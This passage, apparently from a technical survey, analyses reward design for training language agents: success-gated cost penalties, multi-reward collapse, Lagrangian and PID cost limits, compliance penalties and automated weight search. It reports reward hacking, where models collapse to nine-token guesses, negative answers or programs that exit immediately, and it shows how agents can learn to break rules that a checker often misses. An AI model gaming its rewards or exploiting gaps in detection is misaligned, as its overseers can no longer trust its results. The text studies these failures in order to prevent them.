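This is an ordinary cost penalty applied only to successes. Since κ is always below 1, every success outscores every failure, as the ordering rule requires. Chen and colleagues gated their discount on tool calls in the same way for mathematics problems.

Gating changes what an ideal learner can lose. A policy with success rate p scores at most p, and a rival with success rate p′ scores at least p′/(1 + λ). The policy with the highest average reward must therefore satisfy

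p ≥ p′/(1 + λ)

With a gate, the agent keeps at least half of the best achievable success rate at λ = 1, and at least 90% of it at λ = 1/9. Without a gate, the guarantee only limits the loss in success rate to a fixed number of percentage points. If the best achievable success rate is 10% and the penalties can total 0.1, the agent could stop solving the task altogether, which the gate prevents.

Even with a gate, some values of λ can be harmful, despite the wording of Theorem 2. Suppose short answers are right with probability q and long ones with probability p. Short answers earn more on average whenever q exceeds p/(1 + λ), so at λ = 1 a quick method that is right 30% of the time earns more than a thorough one that is right 55% of the time. The two-reward model excludes this case because its full attempt is as likely as the shortcut to earn both rewards.

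### Experiments with brevity and negative answers

Li and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with replies limited to 512 tokens. One setting gave an auxiliary reward for answering in under 200 tokens, which is compatible with being right. The other gave it for a negative number as the final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers, so this bonus imitates a flaw in a grader and almost always conflicts with correctness.

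The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward or method | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Mean tokens, brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
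| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Dr.GRPO on the plain sum | 0.174 | 0.212 | 9 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| **Gated (TAG, λ = 1)** | **0.453** | **0.581** | **175** | **0.494** | **0.632** |

With the plain sum and a brevity reward, the 4B model stopped working through problems and replied with a bare guess about nine tokens long. The gated reward kept pass@4 at 0.581 and made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone. (The guessing model still beat the untrained one, whose replies averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512. Many were probably cut off before they reached an answer.)

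The 0.9/0.1 result needs a different explanation from the plain sum. With equal weights, collapsing into guessing earned a higher reward. On single attempts, the model trained on correctness alone was right 50.3% of the time and short 19.9% of the time, so it would have scored 0.35 on the average of the two rewards, while the guessing model scored 0.60.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the correctness-only model would have scored 0.47. The model trained on those weights ended with 20.0% accuracy and 100% short answers, which scored only 0.28, even though it could have learned the higher-scoring policy. An ideal learner would have given up at most 11 percentage points of accuracy at these weights, but this model ended 30 points below the correctness-only model. The reward ranked the two policies correctly, so the problem was in the learning process.

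The vanishing weight is a likely cause. Early in training most groups contain no success, and any short run in such a group gets a large advantage. Once the model only guesses, it no longer produces the long solutions that would get a higher reward.

The Lagrangian version fits this explanation. It raised the auxiliary weight while fewer than half the replies earned the auxiliary reward and lowered it otherwise. Once that share passed one half, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The 4B model in the brevity setting still gave very short replies after the bonus was removed, ending at nine tokens and a score of 0.222.

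In the negative-answer setting, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave a pass@4 of 0.616 on the 4B model but 0.040 on the 1.7B model. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2–3%. Smaller weights only delayed the shift to negative answers. A designer who had tested the weights only on the 4B model would have had no reason to expect the failure at 1.7B.

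The minimum rule failed even though it gives no credit to a short wrong answer. It also gives no credit to a long correct answer, so a lucky guess gets a higher reward than a careful 300-token solution. In the negative-answer setting, it could reward the model on only about one problem in twenty. Besides withholding credit for low cost alone, a gate needs to give substantial credit for success alone.

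*ASTRA* (2026), a framework for training tool-using agents, balances task completion against efficiency with what it calls an F1-style reward. The F1 score of two quantities a and b is 2ab/(a + b), so an agent that completes nothing scores zero however efficient it is. Unlike the minimum rule, F1 gives partial credit when one quantity is low. But F1 is symmetric, so completing the whole task at 50% efficiency scores 0.67, the same as completing half of it at 100% efficiency. A designer who cares more about completion would need a version that gives it more weight.

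### Programs and other models

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with programming problems, where correctness meant passing every test and the auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. On Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 0.593 for correctness only, 0.350 for the plain sum and 0.595 for the gated reward. The gated model's programs ran in 434 milliseconds on average, compared with 486 for the correctness-only model. When the researchers lowered the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the model trained on the plain sum wrote programs that exited immediately, and its pass@4 fell to 0.108, while the gated model scored 0.585.

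A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took longer to fail. With the plain sum and the negative-answer reward, its accuracy tracked that of the correctness-only model for most of training, then collapsed to 4.4%, so stopping earlier would have hidden the failure. The gated model finished at 71.1%.

The results for brevity are less one-sided on Llama models, which Li and colleagues trained on easier problems with a 128-token limit for the bonus. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain sum kept accuracy between 55% and 62% because the model learned to reason briefly. The gated reward gave 62.7%, and correctness alone gave 76.6%. The model had solved 55% of its problems before training, so groups with no success were probably much rarer. Several other ungated methods still collapsed to bare guesses on this model, so easier problems don't fully prevent this.

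### What the gate does not prevent

On Qwen3-1.7B with the brevity reward, 39% of the gated model's answers were both short and wrong, compared with 7% for the correctness-only model. About 70% of the gated model's short answers were wrong. The gated reward never gave credit for these answers. The model seems to have learned brevity on problems it could solve and then also given short answers to problems it couldn't. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 31.0% to 28.2%, and on the 4B model it fell from 50.3% to 43.8%.

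Reducing λ did not restore the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model, and accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, with no steady trend. Differences of about two points are within the noise. One reason is that standardisation still cancels λ when every run in a group succeeds. If all eight answers in a group are correct and two of them are short, the short ones have an advantage of 1.73 at any λ. Favouring short correct answers is much less dangerous than rewarding short failures, but the designer still has less control over the trade-off than the formula suggests.

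A gated cost term also gives the agent no reason to save tokens when it fails. On an impossible task, a run scores 0 whether it uses its whole token budget or stops after a few steps. A company whose agent often gets impossible tasks may therefore need a separate limit on token use.

The study has other limits. Li and colleagues used artificial auxiliary rewards so that they would know how far each conflicted with correctness, and each was a yes-or-no bonus instead of a graded cost. The theorems cover only two binary rewards and a single choice. The models answered mathematics problems or wrote programs in one reply, so the results do not directly cover an agent that makes dozens of tool calls.

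### Normalising the rewards separately

The weight cancels out when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so another possible remedy is to change that step and leave the reward alone. Dr.GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group of eight failures, each short run's advantage is then 0.75w, so it depends on the weight again, rising from 0.075 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.375 at 0.5.

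Dr.GRPO failed in every column of the mathematics table, where Li and colleagues used it only with equal weights. Equal weights favour the shortcut even without the division, so the failure doesn't show whether Dr.GRPO would work with a small auxiliary weight. In the two-reward model, it should work if the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below ρ. On hard problems, this condition is easier to meet than GRPO's, though the hardest problems still don't meet it.

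MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues published in 2026, standardises each reward separately across the group and adds the results. This stops a reward with a wide range from outweighing one with a narrow range. It still rewards short runs when all eight runs in a group fail, because the correctness scores are all zero and the brevity scores give each short run 1.73. In the mathematics experiments, MO-GRPO did as badly as the plain sum.

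Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which sometimes does better than GRPO in the two-reward model. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO always moves the policy towards the shortcut if η is below 0.18. Above that value, the result depends on the starting policy, and a policy that mostly makes full attempts can keep doing so.

GDPO, a 2026 method by Liu, Dong and colleagues, belongs to the same family. Li and colleagues describe it as normalising each reward before summation, but did not include it in their experiments. Normalising the rewards separately lets a designer apply the weights afterwards. A short failure in the group of eight would then have an advantage of 0.17 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.87 at 0.5, while a lone success in another group would have 2.65 from the correctness reward. In theory, this is a strong alternative to gating. The MO-GRPO experiments added the standardised rewards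 with equal weight, so they do not test this weighting.

A KL penalty could not replace the gate in these experiments. When Li and colleagues added one to the plain sum with β = 0.01, both models collapsed in both mathematics settings. At β = 1 neither model collapsed, but their accuracy stayed close to its starting level.

### Choosing which reward controls the gate

For an agent with a reliable verifier, the choice of gate is usually obvious. When it isn't, Li and colleagues offer a way to choose. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and use the reward that moved its copy least, which they call the anchor. They then discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

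The measure is the reverse KL divergence per token, which has the same direction as the usual KL penalty. On Qwen3-4B it was 1.01 for correctness and 4.18 for brevity, so correctness became the anchor, as it did in every other setting.

The direction of the KL divergence matters because a model that finds a shortcut starts to write text that the original would almost never write. Suppose 5% of the copy's replies are of this new kind and the rest are unchanged. The forward KL is averaged over text from the original model, which almost never includes the new replies, so it can't exceed −log 0.95, or about 0.05, however strange they are. The reverse KL has no such ceiling and grows as the new replies become less likely under the original. On Qwen3-4B, the forward KL was 0.68 for correctness and 0.15 for brevity, so choosing by forward KL would have favored brevity.

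The procedure assumes that at least one reward has no unusual shortcut, and that learning to succeed requires less change than learning to cheat. The second assumption could easily fail for agents. Before Pang's model learned from examples, it never made a tool call in the required format, so learning to succeed would have required a large change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small drift does not guarantee that a reward matches what the designer wants.

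### When gating stops an agent from using its tools

An agent can be brief without solving the task, but it may have to learn to use tools before it can succeed. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *FaithEyes* that, in such cases, rewarding tool use only when the task is solved can do harm.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code that crops or enlarges part of the picture. Earlier models often cropped the wrong region and answered correctly anyway, so the researchers rewarded helpful crops. The same model, given a different prompt, judged whether each new image showed what the question asked about. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 more depending on the share of its tool calls that both ran and produced a helpful image. It lost 0.2 for bad formatting and another 0.2 for an answer that did not follow from its reasoning.

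In one version, the tool reward counted only when the answer was correct. During training, the share of tool calls that failed to run spiked twice, reaching about 18%. The number of calls then dropped towards zero and never recovered, as the model learned to answer directly. When the tool reward counted whether or not the answer was correct, failures stayed low and the model settled at about one call per question.

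Wang and colleagues explain that on a question the model can't answer, the gated reward is zero whether the code works or not. Broken code therefore carries no penalty on the questions where the model most needs practice. The same lack of signal that keeps a model from learning to guess in *Multi-Reward Hacking* keeps it from learning to write working code here.

The comparison covers only tool calls and code failures, so it doesn't show how much the loss of tool use reduced accuracy. A separate experiment suggests the reduction might be modest. When Wang and colleagues stopped scaling the tool reward by helpfulness, the share of correct runs with a helpful image fell from 53.1% to 9.8% on one high-resolution benchmark, but average accuracy on perception tasks fell only from 79.4% to 78.1%.

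Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had the opposite experience in *OPENREWARD*. They trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using tools that search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. The model earned a reward of 1 for the right verdict and up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools, but only if the verdict was right.

Without any tool reward, the model stopped searching and its accuracy fell. When Hu and colleagues kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the model searched far too much, because it could earn credit for suitable searches even when its verdict was wrong. Changing the tool weight from 0.5 to 1 while keeping the gate made no statistically significant difference. (The ungated reward ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that it also penalised some tool choices and so differed in more than the gate.)

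The two tasks differ in how often the model answers correctly and can earn the gated tool reward. A model that picks between two answers at random is right half the time, so a group of five attempts contains at least one correct verdict about 97% of the time. The model in *OPENREWARD* therefore received the gated tool reward from the start. Questions about small details in large images are harder to guess, and Wang and colleagues had removed the ones their model already answered reliably. Many groups may therefore have had no correct answer and earned no tool credit.

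The rewards also differ in how easily a model can collect them without doing useful work. In *FaithEyes*, the tool term is a ratio, so one helpful crop earns the full 0.2 and further crops add nothing. The term also depends on what the tool returned. Hu and colleagues gave credit for the choice of tool, which a model can earn without using the results, and their tool weight was more than twice as large. Even so, accuracy declined when Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the *FaithEyes* tool term above 0.2, most sharply on reasoning tasks.

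These results support gating cost terms, because an agent that fails at low cost has done nothing worth rewarding. They also support rewarding a skill even when the task fails, if the agent rarely succeeds without that skill and the reward term is small and measures useful work. If the agent already succeeds fairly often, gating the skill's reward is less likely to stop it from learning the skill and can prevent needless tool calls.

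Penalties for breaking rules work badly if they apply only when the task is solved. If Yu's banking assistant fails to pay a bill and also sends money to a stranger, a reward gated on success gives it 0, the same as for a harmless failure. Requiring both success and compliance before giving any credit would still score the two failures the same. To teach the assistant not to send the money on a task it can't complete, the penalty has to apply to failed runs as well.

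## Setting limits on cost and trust violations instead of prices

Every reward so far needs a weight on cost or trust violations. Few designers know what that weight should be, but they often know what limit they want. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a customer-service agent for the delivery company Meituan. The agent was supposed to hand out vouchers in fewer than 30% of disputes. A manager can take a figure like that from a budget, but a budget doesn't show how many points of customer satisfaction a voucher is worth. Likewise, a bank's rule against paying strangers doesn't specify how many completed tasks would make up for one such payment.

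### From a limit to a weight

With a limit d on average cost, the problem becomes

maximise E[S] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The usual method moves the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = E[S] − λ·(E[C] − d)

The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise L, and a separate rule adjusts λ after each batch of runs:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C̄ − d))

Here C̄ is the batch's average cost and η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 4 tool calls per run, the latest batch averaged 6, and η is 0.05. The weight λ rises by 0.05 × (6 − 4) = 0.1. If λ started at zero, each tool call now has to raise the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points to avoid lowering the expected reward. If the next batch also averages 6 calls, λ rises to 0.2, while an average of 3 would lower it to 0.05. λ settles when the batches average 4 calls, or at zero if the agent stays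 below the limit without any penalty.

The harder of the two invented tasks, where a fixed weight of 0.3 worked and 1.5 made the agent give up, shows why setting a limit is useful. Suppose the designer wants an average cost of at most 0.5. With β at 0.1, the weight that achieves this is 1.19, and the agent succeeds 57% of the time, the highest rate possible at that cost. At a weight of 1.1 it would succeed 71% of the time at an average cost of 0.60, and at 1.3 it would succeed 38% of the time at 0.37. The update can find the right weight from the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

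Someone still has to choose the limit, but people can debate it in terms they understand. In this task, moving the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 increases success by 14 points. The multiplier also roughly indicates how much the limit holds back performance, because in theory it settles at the "shadow price", the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests this on a simulated factory that may emit only 30% as much carbon as it would without a limit. The learned multiplier rose from zero to about 1.40, while the exact shadow price was 1.20. That is close enough to show a designer that a limit greatly reduces performance, but not accurate enough to use in calculations.

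### Why the weight overshoots

The multiplier λ adds up past violations, so it responds late. Suppose λ has just reached 0.1 in the tool-call example, and the next five batches average 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3 calls. λ then goes to 0.2, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15. It is highest when the agent has already come down to the limit, so the agent keeps cutting calls it was allowed to make. Later λ falls too far, and the number of calls climbs again.

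Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the formula itself in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed policy with average cost c, λ affects L only through λ(d − c). The λ that minimises this is zero if c is below d and the largest allowed value if c is above it. Solving for λ exactly would therefore make the weight jump between these two values whenever the cost crossed the limit, even with perfect measurements. Updating λ in small steps avoids the jump but causes the delay.

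The method replaces the straight line λ(d − c) with a curve that has a single lowest point, which a quick numerical search finds after each batch. The curve includes a second average of cost that gives more weight to high-reward runs, and λ becomes positive once the two averages add up to more than the limit d. If every run cost the same, this would happen at half the limit. The penalty therefore starts while the agent is still within the limit and grows gradually.

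On a simulated four-legged robot, average cost exceeded the limit in 38.7% of training updates with an ordinary multiplier and in 6.7% with the new method, while reward stayed almost the same. On a two-legged robot, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. Part of the improvement on the four-legged robot came from staying further below the limit of 25, since the final average cost was 19.7 instead of 22.5. But a version that used a fixed formula to start the penalty early still broke the limit in 24.8% of updates, so the extra margin explains only part of the improvement. Oddly, the new method's weight changed at least ten times as much per update as the ordinary multiplier did. The tests covered robots and video games, so whether the method helps language agents is an open question.

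An older remedy, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, borrows the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller from engineering. It reacts to the current excess, its trend and its accumulated total. Someone has to set the strength, or gain, of each reaction. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the gain on the trend in a simulated driving task and found a violation rate of 51% at a gain of 1 and 99.8% at 0.001. With several limits at once, *LOCU* (2026) found only a narrow range of settings that held cost reasonably steady near its limits. This matters to a designer who wants separate limits on cost and trust.

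So the designer now has to choose a step size or a few gains instead of one weight. This is still usually better, because anyone can spot a badly tuned controller by comparing the measured cost with the limit. A badly chosen weight is harder to spot because there is no target to compare the cost with.

A multiplier can't reach agents in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, though. With the three agents from earlier and a cost limit of 0.5, the multiplier rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so the agent keeps switching between the two extremes. The average cost over training may meet the limit even if no single checkpoint does.

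### A limit on vouchers

Gao and colleagues used a PID controller in training their voucher agent, a method they call Cost-aware Multi-turn Policy Optimization (CMPO). The agent negotiates with customers whose food arrived late, damaged or incomplete. A second language model plays the customer and rates its satisfaction from 1 to 5 at the end, and a third scores each of the agent's turns against service principles. The reward for a turn combines the two scores and subtracts λ if the agent issues a voucher. With e for the current voucher rate minus the limit, the update is

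λ ← λ + K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δe

with the result kept between zero and a maximum. K_P does the job of η in the plain update, K_I responds to the sum of past errors, and K_D to the latest change.

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model issued vouchers in 77.5% of disputes with difficult customers. After training, it issued them in 30.8%, and the 14-billion-parameter version did so in 27.5%. With easier customers, the trained models' rates were 34.6% and 28.7%, respectively. The larger model met the 30% limit in both settings, while the smaller one exceeded it in both, though only slightly with difficult customers. A designer who cannot accept a rate above 30% would have to train with a lower limit.

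Gao and colleagues also retrained the smaller model without parts of the method. With no penalty, the voucher rate was 38.8%. A simpler multiplier update oscillated and ended at 34.5%. A fixed weight lowered the rate to 24.6% and gave the lowest satisfaction of the group, 2.52 compared with 2.74 for the full method. They conclude that a fixed penalty is too inflexible. But they report only one fixed weight, and a somewhat smaller one might also have brought the rate close to 30%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a controller saves the designer from searching for the right weight than that no fixed weight would work.

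The agent with no penalty scored 2.60 on satisfaction, so the limit doesn't seem to have cost any. The gap of 0.14 is not much larger than the full method's standard deviation of 0.10 over three evaluations. (The results also depend on simulated customers, who may be easier to placate with words than hungry ones.)

A limit leaves open how the agent meets it, as when Li and colleagues' model met its brevity target by guessing.

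### Averages and individual runs

An average limit lets the agent spend more where spending helps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, chose one for this reason when they trained small mathematics models to write shorter answers, since an olympiad problem takes more tokens than simple arithmetic. They found that a penalty on every token drove the answers towards extreme brevity, so they penalised only the tokens above the budget B:

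reward = S − λ·max((L − B)/B, 0)

where L is the answer's length. They also capped λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer that training allows. At that cap, even the longest correct answer scores no lower than a wrong short one. This is the ordering rule from earlier, and it overrides the limit. If the model still writes too much when λ reaches the cap, the weight can't rise any further.

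Training with a budget of 2,000 tokens made one model's answers 52% shorter across four test sets, and its accuracy went from 51.1% to 50.3%. Training on correctness alone shortened the answers by 33% and left accuracy at 48.4%. With the budget, answers still averaged 2,462 tokens on the test sets and 3,976 on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The multiplier held down the average length on the training problems, but that didn't guarantee the same average on a harder mix of problems.

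A limit on the average also gives no guarantee for any single run, which is the more common objection to such limits. One customer's run can exceed a fixed token allowance even if other customers' shorter runs keep the average under the limit. One response is to limit the share of runs that go over budget. If C is 1 for a run that goes over budget and 0 otherwise, then E[C] is that share, and a designer can cap it at 5% by setting d to 0.05.

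Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Their agents write code to operate simulated apps, or move through a small grid world, and each run has its own budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. The prompt includes the agent's total budget and how much is left. Lamb and colleagues learned a separate multiplier for each budget, because with one limit across all budgets, the agent could break the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones.

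They compared this with several simpler rewards. At each budget, they measured how often the agent solved the task within the budget, and how many percentage points each reward's success rate fell below the best one. The table gives the average shortfall over eight experiments for five of the rewards.

| Reward | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|
| Multiplier on going over budget, plus a charge for the size of the excess | 2.92 |
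| No credit for any run over budget | 3.33 |
| −1 for any run over budget | 6.00 |
| Multiplier on going over budget, alone | 7.46 |
| Stop every training run at its budget | 7.56 |

The multiplier worked well only when combined with a penalty based on the size of the excess. Giving no credit to runs over budget worked almost as well, and the 0.4-point difference means little with one training seed per setting. So when a limit applies to every run, a designer can write it into the definition of success and may not need a multiplier. Letting the agent go over budget during training also worked better than cutting it off, probably because it then learns from its overruns.

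The penalty of −1 generally gave the best compliance, but it ranks any failure within budget above a success that exceeds the budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest that it made the agent hesitate near the limit and solve somewhat fewer tasks.

### What a finite price on violations allows

A company can make up for an expensive run with a cheap one. It can't make up for a payment to a stranger by handling the next bill properly, and this is where prices do worst. Suppose that breaking a rule raises the chance of success by 0.3, and that the checker catches half of all violations. If each caught violation costs λ, breaking the rule changes the average reward by

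0.3 − 0.5λ

The penalty deters the agent only if λ exceeds 0.6. In general, λ must exceed g/q, where g is the gain in success and q is the probability of detection. If the checker detects one violation in ten, λ must be above 3, which is three times the credit for solving the task.

Designers seldom know the gain from breaking the rule or the detection rate. The gain varies from task to task, so with a λ just above 0.6, breaking the rule still raises the expected reward wherever it adds 0.8 to the chance of success. The detection rate is hard to estimate because missed violations leave no record. Training can also lower that rate, since the agent gets more reward from the kinds of violation that the checker misses.

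Setting λ very high makes the agent give up again. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds a quarter of the time and breaks a rule by accident a fifth of the time, and the checker again catches half of the violations. At λ = 3, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = −0.05, so the agent does better by not trying. A multiplier with a limit of zero violations eventually has the same effect. Its weight rises after every batch with a caught violation and never falls, because the number of violations can't go below zero.

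### Scoring compliance or filtering for it

AgentLTL sets a finite penalty for breaking each rule. Compliance makes up half of its reward, so breaking a rule that carries 10% of the compliance weight lowers the reward by 0.05. A correct answer earns 0.225 more than a wrong one in the right format, because the wrong one still gets a tenth of the 0.25 available. If we ignore the term for resemblance to a model solution, breaking the rule raises the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 22 percentage points.

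In the experiments, this seems to have done little harm. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 simple examples and tested it on 360 harder tasks. Accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and average compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure that they left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. But the tools are synthetic and perform integer arithmetic, and the correct answer comes from carrying out the procedure, so the agent has little to gain by breaking the rules. The main results also compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the compliance term.

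A graded score rewards a run that follows most of the rules more than one that follows few. This helps with a model that starts out with 13% of its answers right, because it would rarely succeed without breaking a rule.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* trains the model to imitate only runs that succeed with no denied calls (u = 1 and v = 0). The training does not use Yu's formula r = u − λv, where u is success, v is the number of denied calls and λ is the penalty weight.

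Yu's filter kept 158 of 2,351 runs, with at most eight per task. Training an agent to imitate them reduced the share of held-out runs with a violation from 37.2% to 28.8%. Filtering only for success, without the checker, reduced it to 30.8%. Most successful runs already had no violations, so filtering for violations as well added very little.

Much of the useful information was in the rejected runs. Yu paired accepted runs with runs on the same task that broke a rule, cut each of the latter off just after the denied call, and trained the model to prefer the accepted run. With 113 such pairs, the share of runs with violations fell to the 10.3% mentioned earlier, and overall task success rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. When the rejected runs were failures without any violation, the share stayed at 31.9%. The reply to the complaint about wasted data is therefore to use the violations as examples of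 what not to do. This also deals with violations in failed runs, which a gate on success can't discourage, because the rejected half of a pair need not have solved the task. (The preference training has two weights of its own, one of which controls how close the model stays to its starting point, so some tuning remains.)

A filter also depends on detection. Suppose again that breaking a rule adds 0.3 to the chance of success and the checker catches half of the violations. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, one that breaks the rule passes the filter with probability 0.5(p + 0.3), which is higher whenever p is below 0.3. Training with this filter would therefore teach the agent to cheat on hard tasks. Yu's checker examines every tool call, so it doesn't miss violations at random, but it can only apply the rules as coded. Those rules allow a payment to anyone already in the account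 history, even if an attacker requested it.

The checker can also wrongly refuse actions. In 26 of the 71 successful training runs that contained a denied call, it had refused the action the user asked for. The filter threw those runs out, whereas a penalty would only have lowered their scores. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through the checker before any training, to look for such refusals.

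Compliance improved partly because the trained model avoided acting. It almost stopped sending money, and permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Success on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7% because the model no longer created the calendar events that some of them required. In a separate airline test, a model trained on preference pairs broke no rules about changing bookings because it didn't change any in 60 simulated conversations.

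The method also did not eliminate violations, and about one run in ten still contained one. Yu therefore keeps the checker running after training so that it can block a forbidden call before it takes effect. The checker intervened in 8.8% of runs, compared with 39.2% before training.

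## Letting search or learning choose the weights

Limits and filters remove some weights, but most rewards keep a few, and designers usually set them by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that for eight papers on driving agents, the researchers all wrote a weighted sum and then changed the weights or terms by hand until the agent drove well enough. Of the ten papers that the study examined most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward and the related settings.

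A program can try many more weight settings than the handful a person tries when tuning by hand, and it can judge them all by the same score instead of partly by eye.

### A loop around the training run

Write w for the list of weights, π_w for the policy that training produces with them, and O for the outcome measure. The problem is to find

w* = argmax_w O(π_w)

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use the term "reward design problem" for choosing a whole reward function, not only its weights. They score each trained policy by how well it follows an instruction.

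No formula gives O(π_w), so the search needs two levels. An outer program proposes weights, an inner training run uses them to produce an agent, and the outer program uses the agent's score to choose the next weights. Because the inner run never uses O, the designer can pick an outcome measure that would be too slow or too sparse to train on, such as a reviewer's verdict on fifty finished runs.

The search can be slow because every proposal requires a training run. Ten values each for λ_C, λ_T and β make 1,000 combinations. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, takes about ten days to train on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Even 80 such runs, one after another, would take more than two years.

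Search algorithms save compute by stopping poor candidates early. One of them, DEHB, first trains many candidates for a ninth of the full length (in the set-up described below), then the promising ones for a third, and finally the best for the full length. But a short run's results may not hold in a long one. Li and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model collapsed only late in training, so a search would have promoted its reward weights at every stage but the last.

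Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport*, try to avoid some of the training runs. They train policies at a few values of one weight, then fit a second model that estimates how a policy trained at an intermediate value would act. Their example is a cancer-treatment policy that balances shrinking the tumour against harm to the immune system, and the right balance differs between patients. The method handles one weight at a time, so a designer with three weights would still need a search.

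### Weights and training settings depend on each other

A search over only the weights has to hold the training algorithm's settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, constant. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues showed in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) that this can give misleading results, because the best weights depend on the hyperparameters and vice versa.

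They first mapped how reward weights and hyperparameters depend on each other in a simulated moon landing. For each pairing of a reward weight with a hyperparameter, they tried 100 values of each and trained ten agents per combination, or 100,000 agents per pairing. This is feasible only for a task that takes very little compute. The best weight on distance changed a great deal with the hyperparameters, while the best weight on tilting stayed near zero almost regardless of them. At some settings, a small change in a weight made otherwise successful training fail.

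Dierkes and colleagues then ran DEHB on four simulated tasks with two standard training algorithms, PPO and SAC. Each search used as much compute as 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. The table gives median scores for six combinations of task and algorithm. Higher is better, except for landing time.

| Task and algorithm | Default settings | Search weights only | Search hyperparameters only | Search both |
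|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing time, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Landing time, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant robot's distance, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid's distance, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid's distance, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Dirt wiped from a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Searching the reward weights and the hyperparameters together clearly helped on the humanoid, the hardest of the walking tasks. On the ant and the table, searching only the hyperparameters achieved nearly the whole gain, as did searching only the weights for landing with SAC. The best argument for searching both is that a designer can't know in advance which case applies to a new task. The joint search also needed no larger a budget. With SAC, it usually matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its budget.

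The method used to search the weights mattered less. In one version, DEHB chose the hyperparameters while the weights were drawn at random, and the humanoid still reached 5,913 with SAC. However, people had already chosen the reward terms and given each weight a rough size. The search range for most weights ran from zero to the next power of ten above the default.

The outer loop can also optimize for reliability. When Dierkes and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the score from its mean, the results of the humanoid trained with SAC varied by 1% instead of 12%, and its median distance did not fall.

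These agents were robots, but language agents have a similar dependence. When a team tunes β as a training setting, it also changes the effective weights on cost and trust.

*Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) sets up a joint search of this kind for car parking, covering three training settings and eleven reward variables. The penalty for a collision, for example, can be anywhere from 0 to 50. Another variable is the score an episode needs to end early as a success. When a search can change what counts as success, the designer has to compare candidates by a separate, fixed standard.

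### Changing the weights during training

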